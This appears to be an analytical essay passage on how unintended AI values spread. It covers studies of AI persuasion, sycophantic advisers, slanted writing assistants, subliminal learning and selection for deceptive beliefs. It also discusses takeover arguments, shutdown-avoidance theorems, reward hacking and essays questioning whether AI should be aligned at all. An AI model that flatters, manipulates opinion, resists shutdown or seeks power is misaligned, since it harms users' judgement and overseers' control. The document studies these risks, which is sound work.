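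On average, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 moved opinions by 11.8 points, and a version from August 2024 by 8.6 points. The two were probably the same size, so the difference seems to come from how OpenAI trained the model after pretraining. Using ten times as much computing power in pretraining adds only an estimated 1.6 points. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point. If OpenAI wasn't trying to make GPT-4o more persuasive, the extra 3 points were a side effect.

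A company that wanted a persuasive model could get one cheaply. The researchers trained a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's mind, then used it to choose the best of at least twelve replies at each turn. This raised the persuasive effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the older GPT-4o. Instructing models to give facts and evidence also worked well, but the methods that made models more persuasive made their claims less accurate. El and Zou found a similar side effect when they trained models on an audience's approval.

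These trials don't show how AI compares with a skilled person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that made this comparison, with 6,923 participants. In three, AI systems and several groups of people tried to change participants' minds about ten British policy questions. Most of the human groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

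| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Average shift in opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 points |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 3 hours of practice conversations | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8 hours of paid research and some practice | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 points |

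The AI systems did better than every group, by margins from 4.1 points over the coached debaters to 8.2 points over the random members of the public. The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. The tool made them use more facts but didn't significantly improve their results.

The AI's advantage came mainly from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37. Across all groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. How much participants thought a partner had made up was almost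 unrelated to how much the partner had actually made up.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, talking with an AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

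These effects fade. In the 2025 trials, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the later study, 2,782 participants rated their opinions again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later. If the effect kept shrinking by 60% a month, almost none would remain after ten months, so the decline probably slows, though the two studies used different models and participants.

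The effect of a single conversation is a poor estimate of the effect of an assistant that someone uses every week. Suppose each weekly conversation moves an opinion by 1 point, and four-fifths of the existing shift remains at the next conversation. About 41% of a shift would then remain after a month, close to the measured figure, and the total shift would level off at 5 points. This assumes that later conversations move opinion as much as the first.

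The debaters chose the ten issues on which they expected to argue most persuasively, so opinions on those issues may have been unusually easy to change. More importantly, every model in these trials argued for a position because the researchers told it to. The results show how much a system could change opinions if it tried, but a misaligned assistant that merely likes agreement, or prefers AI-written text, may never try.

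### Slanted writing assistants

A system can also change people's opinions while helping them with something else. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, based on the older model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant favour social media for half of these participants and criticise it for the other half.

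Participants whose writing assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and the assistant critical of social media had an equally large effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The two assistants shifted survey opinions by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations, which are small effects.

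Laziness doesn't fully explain the result. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and those who spent four to six minutes on the task still wrote posts that leaned towards the assistant's view. People who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, but only 30% of them said the suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 10% of people who agreed with it.

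Some of the same researchers later ran two more experiments, with just over 2,500 participants in total, on subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw the biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a scale from 1 to 5. That is nearly an eighth of the scale's range, about as large as the effects of the persuasive conversations. The shift also appeared in people who accepted none of the suggestions.

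The researchers told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but neither message reduced the shift. This surprised them because similar warnings do protect people against misinformation. One possible reason is that readers can reject a false claim, while a slanted assistant mostly affects which arguments come to mind. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people write with an opinionated assistant, fits this explanation, though it wasn't designed to establish cause and effect. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw.

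These assistants were not trained to persuade. Any consistent leaning in the text a model suggests could have a similar effect, even if its developer never noticed it. But the experimenters made the slant very strong. In Jakesch and colleagues' study, 86% of the full sentences the assistant suggested supported the chosen side, and a deployed assistant would rarely be so one-sided. The experimenters also surveyed people in the same session as the writing task, so their results don't show whether the change lasts.

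### Advice that takes the user's side

A sycophantic assistant has no fixed position to pass on, but it can still change how people behave. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first measured how common sycophancy is in 11 models. When asked for personal advice, the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but the models on average told 51% of them that they weren't.

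In the more realistic of the study's two experiments, 800 people each talked to a chatbot about a real quarrel from their past. The researchers had made the chatbot sycophantic for some of them and not for others. After eight exchanges, people who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a scale from 1 to 7 and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. The effects were larger in the other experiment, in which 804 people read about an invented quarrel and imagined being in it. The journal version (Cheng et al., 2026) covers three experiments with 2,405 participants in all.

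Both groups in the live experiment received advice from an AI, so the sycophantic chatbot may have made people more stubborn, or the other chatbot may have made them more conciliatory than they would have been without advice. A third group that only thought about the quarrel for ten minutes would help to distinguish between these explanations. The comparison is useful either way to a company choosing between the two chatbots.

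Sycophancy pushes the behaviour of both people in a quarrel in the same direction. If two sisters fall out and each consults the same assistant, both may come away surer that the other should apologise. Across many users, the assistant would then promote self-justification without ever arguing for it.

Some of these effects may build up with use. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants, including one that followed a representative sample of Americans for three weeks. Sycophantic AI reliably made people feel good in the moment, but the studies found no sign that it made them humbler about their own views or closer to those around them, the way support from other people usually does. Friends and relatives can correct a distorted view of a quarrel, but they have fewer chances to do so if talking to them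 starts to feel like hard work.

Sycophancy also affects how confident people are in their factual beliefs. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. A popular chatbot's default replies made them more confident but brought them no closer to the rule.

Even a careful user could become overconfident by counting an AI assistant's agreement as evidence. Suppose a user thinks a theory is 50% likely to be true, and believes that the assistant agrees with true theories twice as often as with false ones. If the assistant agrees five times and the user treats each reply as independent evidence, the odds rise from 1:1 to 32:1, and the user becomes 97% sure. But if the assistant agrees with everything, its agreement is not evidence, and the user should still be at 50%.

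In a simulation, warning users that a chatbot might be sycophantic only partly protected them. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models users who reason perfectly from what they believe about the chatbot. Users who knew that it might be sycophantic, but not how sycophantic it was, became confident in a false belief much less often than unsuspecting users, though some still did. When the chatbot flattered them constantly, they recognized the sycophancy and stopped trusting it. This suggests that moderate flattery could mislead informed users more than extreme flattery does, although no real people took part.

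### From one model to another

Developers often train one model on text another has written, because this is cheaper than paying people to write it. If the text openly expresses a value, the new model can learn that value. Tice and colleagues' synthetic stories about well-behaved AI systems worked this way. A developer can look for text that openly expresses a value and remove it.

A trait could also pass through text that has nothing to do with it, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) called *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes their procedure. A teacher model is told, for example, that it loves cats, and then continues lists of random three-digit numbers. The researchers delete every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and train a student model on the rest without showing it the instructions about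 cats. When they ask the student to name its favourite animal, it sometimes says cats.

If this worked for any trait and any kind of training, filtering could not make a misaligned model's output safe to train on. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen, a small open-weight model. Nief and colleagues tested when it happens in open-weight models and found it fragile.

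Their main finding concerns LoRA, a training method that leaves the original network unchanged and trains a small add-on, whose size depends on a setting called its rank. The effect appeared only at middle ranks. It was strongest at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, and it was weak or absent at much lower or higher ranks. It disappeared with full fine-tuning, which can change every number in the network.

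The effect also depended on the instructions given to the model before a conversation. Without any training, Qwen named the wolf 8.9% of the time. After Nief and colleagues trained it on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers, using its usual instructions, it named the wolf up to 50.4% of the time. With blank instructions, the same model never named the wolf more than 13.1% of the time. Much of the effect came from how the add-on processed the word "Qwen" in the instructions. When the researchers switched the add-on off at that word, the preference mostly disappeared.

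This makes it less likely that a trait would spread unnoticed through a whole generation of models, because pretraining changes the entire network and a deployed assistant runs under many different instructions. But developers use LoRA, and they often keep the same standing instructions in training and in use. In one test by Nief and colleagues, both stages used instructions that named ChatGPT, and the model picked the wolf 97.9% of the time. They also couldn't examine the OpenAI models in which Cloud and colleagues had found the effect, because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service. A preference for wolves is also much simpler than a disposition to flatter people or to seek influence.

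### A loop through people and training data

An AI system's values can spread through people and other models in combination. Suppose an assistant has picked up a slight, unintended bias towards remote work.

1. Millions of people ask it to help with memos, posts and company policies. It suggests somewhat more arguments for remote work than against it.
2. Some of them use the suggestions, and some change their minds a little.
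3. What they write ends up on the web and in company records, and developers collect some of it to train new models.
4. The next model learns from this text, so it starts with a leaning towards remote work before anyone has trained it to be an assistant.

Experiments support several of the steps separately. Tests of preferences show that models have unintended leanings, and the studies of writing assistants show that such leanings affect what people write and think. Tice and colleagues found that documents making up about 1% of a model's training text could greatly change the model's choices on their subject. It is much less clear how much AI-assisted writing gets into training data, and how much of its slant remains after developers filter the data.

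Whether a model's leaning grows depends on how much of it reaches the next model. Jakesch and colleagues' figures give a rough estimate of how much passes through people. Their participants' posts moved about a third of the way from what people wrote unaided towards the opinion in the assistant's full suggestions. Suppose everyone uses the assistant, 30% of its leaning passes into their writing, and the next model copies the leaning of that writing exactly. The table shows what would happen to a leaning of 10 points under these assumptions, and what would happen if the leaning instead grew by a fifth with each new model.

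| Model generation | One accident, 30% carried over | Same cause every time, 30% carried over | One accident, 120% carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 13 | 12 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 13.9 | 14.4 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 14.2 | 17.3 |

If a leaning arises by accident in one model, it fades as long as only part of it passes through people's writing into each new model. If training creates the same leaning in every new model, as rewards based on users' approval might, this feedback loop makes the leaning somewhat larger before it levels off. The leaning keeps growing only if each cycle enlarges it, which requires people to exaggerate what the model suggests or the model to exaggerate what people write.

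*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports a laboratory experiment on how readily people follow a biased algorithm. Participants judged whether groups of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, and then saw the algorithm's answer. They changed their own answer 33% of the time when the algorithm disagreed and 0.3% of the time when it agreed. Their slight initial lean towards "sad" had disappeared with practice, but working with a biased algorithm made them more biased again. The task was quick and trivial, though, and people probably give up an opinion about a group of faces more easily than one about the death penalty.

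*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) studies how such loops affect a population. It defines lock-in as a whole population holding confident false beliefs because of a feedback loop. This is narrower than the usual meaning of value lock-in, a state in which one set of values is so entrenched that later correction is very unlikely. In the paper's mathematical model, lock-in requires both a loop and too much trust, because people and the AI each treat the other's view as new evidence when it partly repeats their own. In its simulations, the variety of beliefs shrinks well before the population locks in, so a fall in variety could be a warning.

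The researchers also looked for this sign in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The range of concepts in the conversations narrowed around the release of some new versions of the model, which the researchers regard as partial support for their hypothesis. But a new version can also attract different users or encourage people to bring it different tasks, and either could explain the narrowing. Even if the model did cause it, a narrower range of concepts in chats wouldn't show that a society can't correct its mistakes.

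Using assistants from several companies may not restore much variety, because Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have similar preferences. Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies of slanted writing assistants, worries that AI makes people's thoughts more alike, so he writes down his own thoughts before asking AI for help.

People's values could also lose influence without anyone changing their mind. Suppose a city council uses AI systems to read residents' letters, draft its policies and run its services. Officials would no longer depend on local staff who would refuse an unpopular order, and few people could explain the council's decisions. Researchers call this kind of slow loss of control *gradual disempowerment*. It could happen without a system that seeks power, because each step could be a sensible way to save money. Controlled experiments can't settle how likely it is,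 because nobody can assign some cities to this kind of government and compare them with others decades later.

### Selection among systems

Competition could spread a value even if no model learned from another, by determining which models survive. Companies build new models from successful old ones, reusing their data, designs and sometimes their weights, and drop models that test badly or lose customers.

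Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, studied this with simulated populations. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has two numbers: *v* is how good its effects on the world are, and *a* is how good it looks in a test. A belief is deceptive if it looks good but does harm (*a* > 0 and *v* < 0). The correlation between the two numbers, ρ, is how well the test tracks what matters. If both numbers follow bell curves centred on zero, the share of beliefs that are deceptive at the start is

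1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π).

With a useless test (a correlation of ρ = 0), 25% of the beliefs are deceptive. The share is still about 10% at ρ = 0.8, and it is zero with a perfect test (ρ = 1).

In each generation, a model's chance of being copied is proportional to e^(βF), where F is its average test score and β is how strongly scores affect the choice. For example, if two models score 0.7 and 0.5, the higher-scoring one is copied 55% of the time when β is 1 and 88% of the time when β is 10. The test measures only *a*, so selection favours beliefs that look good, whether or not they are beneficial. With a useless test, the deceptive share rose from the expected 25% to about 35%. Stronger selection mostly made the population settle sooner and had little effect on its final makeup.

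Eicher then drew the beliefs from three groups: benign, neutral and deceptive. When the deceptive group made up 10% of the starting pool, 32% of the beliefs in the final population were deceptive, meaning that they looked good and did harm. The 32% includes some beliefs from the other groups, which the 10% leaves out, so the two figures don't show that deception tripled.

Eicher found that changing the test questions to target common deceptive beliefs didn't help by itself and slightly lowered the models' real value. Gradually improving the test's correlation with real value cut the deceptive share by about 4 percentage points but also lowered test scores, which a company might be reluctant to accept. When Eicher combined both changes and let new models acquire random new beliefs, the deceptive share fell by about 9 points, real value rose and test scores stayed about the same.

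The simulation has no interactions between beliefs and no penalty for harmful models, whereas a real company withdraws a model that causes a scandal. The simulation is most useful for its emphasis on ρ, because some of the experiments with people measure something like it. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated the sycophantic chatbot's answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Users' ratings of advice about quarrels may therefore have a low or even negative correlation with the quality of the advice.

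An assistant can gain a larger share of users without persuading anyone, because small differences in retention add up. Suppose a frank assistant and a flattering one start with equal numbers of users, and each month the frank one keeps 95% of its users while the flattering one keeps 97%. If neither gains new users, the flattering assistant will have 68% of the remaining users after three years.

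### What slows the spread

People's existing convictions reduce the influence of a writing assistant, but they offered less protection in the conversations with persuasive AI. Among people who began by opposing the AI's position, 48% supported it at the end, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to human persuaders. But Hackenburg and colleagues measured this at the end of the conversation, on questions chosen because they were good to argue about. After ten months, most of the average shift had disappeared. Old opinions seem to return, perhaps because friends, newspapers and habit keep reinforcing them.

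How easily an AI system can reach people may matter more than how persuasive it is. Participants in that study were paid, and they typically talked with the chatbot for 14 minutes. Outside a study, few people would spend that long arguing with a chatbot about policy, and many would ignore a message from an unknown sender. An assistant that people already use can reach them much more easily than a campaign's chatbot can.

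Competing systems can cancel out one another's leanings. If one of three equally popular assistants leans 10 points one way, another leans 10 points the other way and the third doesn't lean, the average leaning is zero. This works for leanings that come from one company's choices, such as which positions its model will argue for, but not for faults that competitors share. Sycophancy is one such fault, which Cheng and colleagues found in models from companies in the United States, China and France. Users who switch assistants also correct only some faults, because they will leave an assistant that lectures them about remote work, but many prefer one that flatters them.

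Retraining is the most direct remedy. Wang and colleagues reversed most of the misalignment in one model with 120 good examples, and OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days. But a company has to notice the fault and want to remove it, and Dubiński and colleagues showed that a fault can survive in contexts that nobody tests. Retraining a model also doesn't reverse the influence it has already had on people. Persuasion fades, though, so most of the change in their opinions should disappear once the model stops reinforcing it.

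Laws could require some of these remedies. Lawmakers often favour the simplest one, labels that tell people when an AI wrote something, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which such labels did not make messages less persuasive. The failure of warnings about slanted writing assistants also suggests that labels would not reduce an AI's influence. A regulator might do better to require companies to measure their products' influence. For example, a company could give randomly chosen users different versions of an assistant and survey their opinions several months later. Complaints would not be a reliable measure, because most people who used the slanted assistants thought the suggestions were balanced.

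## Whether such goals would be bad for people

An AI system could have goals that nobody intended, and spread them widely, without doing people much harm. Those who expect great harm usually think the system would seek power at people's expense. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls their reasoning the argument from misalignment, and gives it two premises:

- *Deployment.* People will soon develop and deploy a wide range of misaligned AI agents.
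- *Disempowerment.* Misaligned agents would probably pursue certain values so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would lose power permanently and catastrophically.

If both premises are true, a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those values to a catastrophic degree.

### From green tea to catastrophe

Thorstad, a philosopher, objects that mild misalignment supports the deployment premise but not the disempowerment premise. Suppose a system places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. It is misaligned, and it wouldn't be surprising if companies deployed many systems with faults like this, but nobody expects it to overthrow governments to make people drink more tea. The disempowerment premise requires a much worse fault. The system might care far too little about people losing power, which he calls *catastrophic underweighting*. Or it might value something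 else so much that an achievable amount of that thing would outweigh people's loss of power, which he calls *rapid swamping*. If "misaligned" means having one of these worse faults, the deployment premise is no longer easy to accept.

He also distinguishes what would help an agent from what the agent will do. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people want a salary, few would rob a bank, and almost nobody tries to rule the world. Omohundro and Bostrom gave reasons to think that power is useful for many goals, but anyone arguing for the disempowerment premise must also show that AI agents would lack the scruples that stop most people.

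Thorstad accepts that developers sometimes reward the wrong thing and that systems sometimes learn the wrong goal from a sound reward, but says the known examples fall far short of the required degree and often involve very simple systems. In one, an agent rewarded for seeing as few dry tomato plants as possible put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. He expects language models to do better because they understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

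This is the weakest part of his case. Ngo and colleagues point out that a model can know what people want without adopting it as a goal. The Anthropic model that learned to cheat on coding tasks behaved well in chat but badly as an agent. A model's refusal of an obviously monstrous proposal in chat is weak evidence of how it would act on a long task where the harm is harder to see. He is right that nobody has observed the required degree of misalignment, but a system with no chance of disempowering humanity has little reason to try.

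A small error in a system's values can outweigh everything else it values if the value it places on something never levels off as the amount grows. Suppose a system counts the disempowerment of humanity as a loss of a billion points and each extra cup of green tea as a gain of a thousandth of a point. It would accept the disempowerment of humanity for anything over a trillion cups. Now suppose another system counts the same loss for disempowerment but values N cups at 1,000 × ln(1 + N) points. It values its first cup at 693 points, nearly 700,000 times as much as the first system does, but it values a trillion cups at only about 27,600 points, and no amount of tea that could physically exist would make up for the loss. So a fault that looks mild in everyday use could still be severe in Thorstad's sense. The example assumes that the system adds up its values, whereas someone who refuses to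 rob banks may not be comparing totals at all.

Carlsmith's version of the argument is harder to answer because it requires fewer systems to be dangerous. As Thorstad restates it, Carlsmith claims only that *some* misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways. It is a separate premise that the problem would then grow until humanity is disempowered. Suppose a thousand companies deploy agents and 990 of them have harmless faults. The other ten could still cause a catastrophe. No single agent would have to want all the power, because several agents that each took a moderate amount could together leave people with very little. But Carlsmith then has to show that people and the other 990 systems wouldn't stop them.

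Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the green tea example because it assumes a system that shares people's values apart from one small mistake. They expect training to produce much stranger preferences, few of which would be best satisfied by people living free and happy lives. Such a system could harm people without hating them, just by preferring some other use for the land, energy and materials they depend on. This is a good reply if they are right about training, but the experiments so far don't settle that.

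Evidence of ordinary misalignment doesn't prove misalignment severe enough to support the disempowerment premise. Flattering assistants and agents that cheat on tests are good evidence that companies deploy or build misaligned systems, but not that training tends to produce agents that would accept everyone else losing power in order to achieve their goals. People can also be worse off without any struggle for power, for example if an assistant helps end a good marriage just by agreeing with one spouse.

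### Counting possible goals

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI agents would seek power. Thorstad examines the best-known attempt, a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. The theorem shows that, in a certain sense, most possible goals favour keeping one's options open.

For example, suppose an agent can shut down, which leaves it in one state forever, or stay on and settle in whichever of three other states it likes best. Each of the four states has a different reward, assigned at random. An agent that cares mostly about the long run should shut down only when the shutdown state has the highest reward, which happens in a quarter of the possible assignments. With 99 other states instead of three, it happens in 1%. Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents would tend to avoid shutdown, and they conjecture that the agents would also gather resources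 at everyone else's expense.

Thorstad replies that an agent can avoid shutdown without disempowering anyone. "Power" in the theorem means being well placed to achieve one's goals, so an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek it too. Disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, because it would leave fewer others to make deals with.

He also shows how easily the count can change by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a closed network of 300 harmless states where the agent can only count sheep. If there are three states outside it, Dreamland contains the highest reward in 99% of the assignments. By the same reasoning, nearly all agents would choose to count sheep forever, and developers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. A sensible agent would presumably notice that the 300 states are much alike and value them about equally. If so, the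 number of states is also a poor guide to its choices in the original example.

His best objection is that training doesn't assign values at random. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would give another possible set of values, but he was never equally likely to end up with it. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of bad options doesn't make him more likely to choose one. This seems right, so the theorem can't replace evidence about which goals training favours. He cites a later paper that applies the same approach to trained agents, but he analyses only the original theorem.

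### Losing one part of what people value

If a misaligned system gained control, the damage would depend partly on how much of what people value would survive a small mistake in the system's goals. Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* that almost none of it would. He claims that a future will be nearly worthless unless the goals that shape it reliably inherit the details of human morality, including the standards people use to revise their morality.

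Yudkowsky imagines a mind with every human value except a dislike of repetition. It might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. Another mind might want the right feelings but not care whether they were true, and so constantly feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend when it had done neither. A third might make real discoveries but not value conscious experience, so nobody would be there to enjoy them, though he isn't sure this is possible. Elsewhere he lists sympathy, along with boredom and consciousness, among the qualities whose loss would be worst. A mind with every human value except concern for others might arrange a rich and varied life for itself and use everyone else as raw material.

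*Complexity of value* compares getting an AI's values mostly right to dialing nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly, which doesn't reach someone who is 90% like your friend.

Whether the comparison is fair depends on how the parts of a good future combine. Suppose there are ten parts, each scored from 0 to 1. If a future's worth is the average of its scores, a future with nine perfect scores and one zero is worth 0.9. If its worth is the product of the scores, the same future is worth nothing, and one that scores 0.9 on every part is worth only about 0.35. The truth is probably a mixture, since a life without music can still be very good, but it is hard to see what would be good about a life without consciousness. Yudkowsky claims only that more than one part is essential in this way, not that all of them are. The proofs about omitted attributes show how a strong optimiser could drive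 an omitted part to its minimum, but not how much worth the future would lose as a result.

Yudkowsky argues that most capable minds would explore only as long as exploring was useful. This is his answer to the objection that any such mind would need something like boredom, since an agent that never tries anything new learns little. A system that wanted to hear the best of a thousand songs could play each one once and then repeat the winner forever, while people want new music even after finding a favourite. He would welcome a galaxy of strange, nonhuman beings with pleasures he couldn't understand, but he thinks that welcoming them is itself a human value, and that a system without it would have no reason to create them.

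Grace replied in 2022 that people's values also differ, and this doesn't usually end in catastrophe. If every small difference in values were catastrophic, people would have to regard a future run by their neighbour as nearly worthless, and hardly anyone does.

There are two plausible explanations for why differences between people's values are tolerable. One is that people are very similar in the ways that matter. Nearly everyone has some sympathy, gets bored and is conscious, so a person's values rarely lack anything essential. If this similarity protects us, we need to know whether a system trained on human writing falls within the human range. The other is that no one has ever had enough power to pursue their values to the limit. Rulers who came closer often did terrible things. If limited power protects us, a system's exact values matter less than whether it has rivals and overseers.

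Both explanations are probably partly right. Carlsmith argues that small errors matter most when a system optimises very hard. If so, Grace's reply works better for assistants with modest abilities than for a system that controls everything. But even one of these assistants would differ from a neighbour in that a billion people would have the same one.

### Futures that people don't control

A future that people had lost control of might still be good for somebody. Christiano considered this possibility in *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), which *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* analyses. He distinguished whether an AI system can suffer or enjoy things, which would make its treatment matter morally, from whether we should be glad if it got what it wanted. For example, a conscious system that loved cruelty would matter morally, but nobody should be glad if it got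 what it wanted.

He thinks that some unaligned systems could be good successors to humanity. In one plan, which he admits is implausible, people simulate the Earth until evolution produces an intelligent civilisation, then give that civilisation control of the real world. Nobody would have aligned these beings with us, but pressures like those on our ancestors would have shaped them. People could also test whether these beings seemed kind, and in particular whether they would make the same offer to a civilisation they had simulated themselves. He still considers an aligned AI preferable.

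He is less hopeful about the systems that companies are likely to build. He finds it as accurate to compare AI systems to corporations as to our children, the comparison optimists tend to make, and he imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising something like profit. Matthew Barnett quotes this passage in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* and disagrees. Barnett points out that people already get real satisfaction from arbitrary goals, such as owning a luxury watch, and that an AI system might get the same from making paperclips. He also thinks consciousness may arise easily in complex minds. Many people believe octopuses are conscious, even though our last common ancestor with them was a simple flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago.

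Barnett's argument is most useful where it compares an AI's future with the futures people would actually create, because critics tend to compare it with an ideal one. He judges both by *total utilitarianism*, the view that we should produce as much welfare as possible, no matter whose it is. Most people don't live by this view. They spend their money mainly on themselves and their families, raise animals to eat them, and rarely want to add happy beings to the universe for their own sake. He expects that people who controlled advanced AI would use it mostly for their own consumption, so an AI civilisation trained on human writing might produce at least as much welfare as they would.

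His conclusions therefore depend on whose interests count:

| Moral view | Value of aligning AI | Value of delaying AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare, now and in the far future | Unclear, perhaps about neutral | Unclear |
| Survival of the human species | Clearly good | Good if AI poses a real risk to the species |
| Interests of present people | Clearly good | Probably bad if the risk of extinction is below one in three |

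Delaying advanced AI can be bad for people alive today because the technology might make them much richer and help them live longer. The one-in-three figure comes from the economist Chad Jones, and an invented example shows how such a figure can arise. Suppose life at today's level of consumption is worth 6 units, and consuming 20 times as much adds ln 20, or about 3. A gamble between extinction and this richer life breaks even when the risk of extinction is one in three, since two-thirds of 9 is 6. The break-even risk is lower if the benefits of consumption level off faster. If consuming *c* times as much adds only 1 − 1/*c*, a twentyfold rise adds 0.95, and the break-even risk falls to about 14%.

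One commenter replied that even a total utilitarian should want alignment, because if people stay in control and later find that AI systems would make better use of the universe, they can still hand it over. Barnett answered that this assumes people will choose well and arbitrarily privileges their values. The commenter's argument seems stronger than he allows, because it only requires human values to be more open to correction than those of a system with instrumental reasons to protect its goals. Another commenter observed that if people had fixed their values two hundred years ago, we might still have slavery. But people in control of advanced AI could also entrench their own values.

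Christiano also doubts that we can rely on good outcomes arising by accident. If a system creates conscious minds only because they are useful to it, nothing makes their lives good, so he expects little value to come from them. The system's goals would matter much more than whether it can feel.

AI systems might also deserve better treatment than property gets. In *A reflection on the posts I have written*, Barnett says that denying them the freedom to pursue their own goals requires a specific ethical reason, beyond the fact that they aren't human. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, objects to making AI systems safe and aligned at all if they have moral standing similar to ours. These arguments are about what people would owe AI systems, and a system could deserve fair treatment without deserving control of everyone else's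 future.

People alive today could live comfortably under a system that was kind to them. Thorstad cites the philosopher Adam Bales, who argues that humanity could be disempowered in several senses without an existential catastrophe. But Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that we shouldn't want to be the pets of superintelligent computers, however friendly. Human flourishing includes control over one's own life, which people would lack even if the system treated them very well.

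### Almost-right goals

An almost-right goal might be worse than a completely alien one. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, calls such cases *near misses*. If a system aimed to fill the universe with happy people but its concept of a happy mind were slightly wrong, it might create vast numbers of people with severe depression or anxiety. A system whose only goal was to make paperclips would have no particular reason to create beings that can suffer.

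His extreme case is a system that has learned exactly what people value but, because of a sign error, pursues the worst outcome instead of the best. The more accurately it had learned our values, the worse the result would be. Something similar happened on a small scale in 2016, when an aide to the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign asked the IT staff about a suspicious email. An employee replied that it was "legitimate", and later said he had meant "illegitimate". The mistake helped hackers get into the chairman's account and did more harm than a gibberish reply would have.

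Near misses are most worrying for people who care mainly about preventing suffering. Suppose that by default the future will contain a millionth of the suffering that could physically exist. A system that prevented all suffering would remove only that millionth, while a system that maximized suffering by mistake would add nearly all the rest. Giving a system a concern about suffering would then do more harm than good if the chance of such a reversal were above one in a million. Someone who mainly wants more happiness has less to fear, because a reversal would destroy only the happiness that would exist by default, which is little compared with what could exist.

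Alignment research could therefore raise the risk of a near miss before lowering it. Developers would rarely fall just short of giving a system human values if they never tried to, or if they always succeeded completely.

This is very speculative. Nobody knows how much suffering the future will contain or how much is possible, and developers can check for a reversed sign in several independent ways. Tomasik himself isn't sure that near misses would cause more suffering than alien goals. A paperclip maximiser might simulate minds in agony if this helped it make paperclips, whereas a system with nearly human values might at least avoid torture. Experiments on emergent misalignment support his worry a little, since they show that a model that has learned what people value can also play a character who opposes it. But hostile answers in a chat are only weak evidence that an AI would cause suffering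 on a vast scale.

### Evolution and moral convergence

The worst of these futures require a system that pursues its goals hard enough to override people's interests. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that language models have no drive of their own to survive, dominate or compete, though they do absorb human values from the text they learn from. In his account, values began with living things, which must keep rebuilding themselves or die. Natural selection gave animals internal warnings of danger, such as a dislike of bitter tastes that makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. A language model doesn't maintain itself, and it produces text for other people's purposes.

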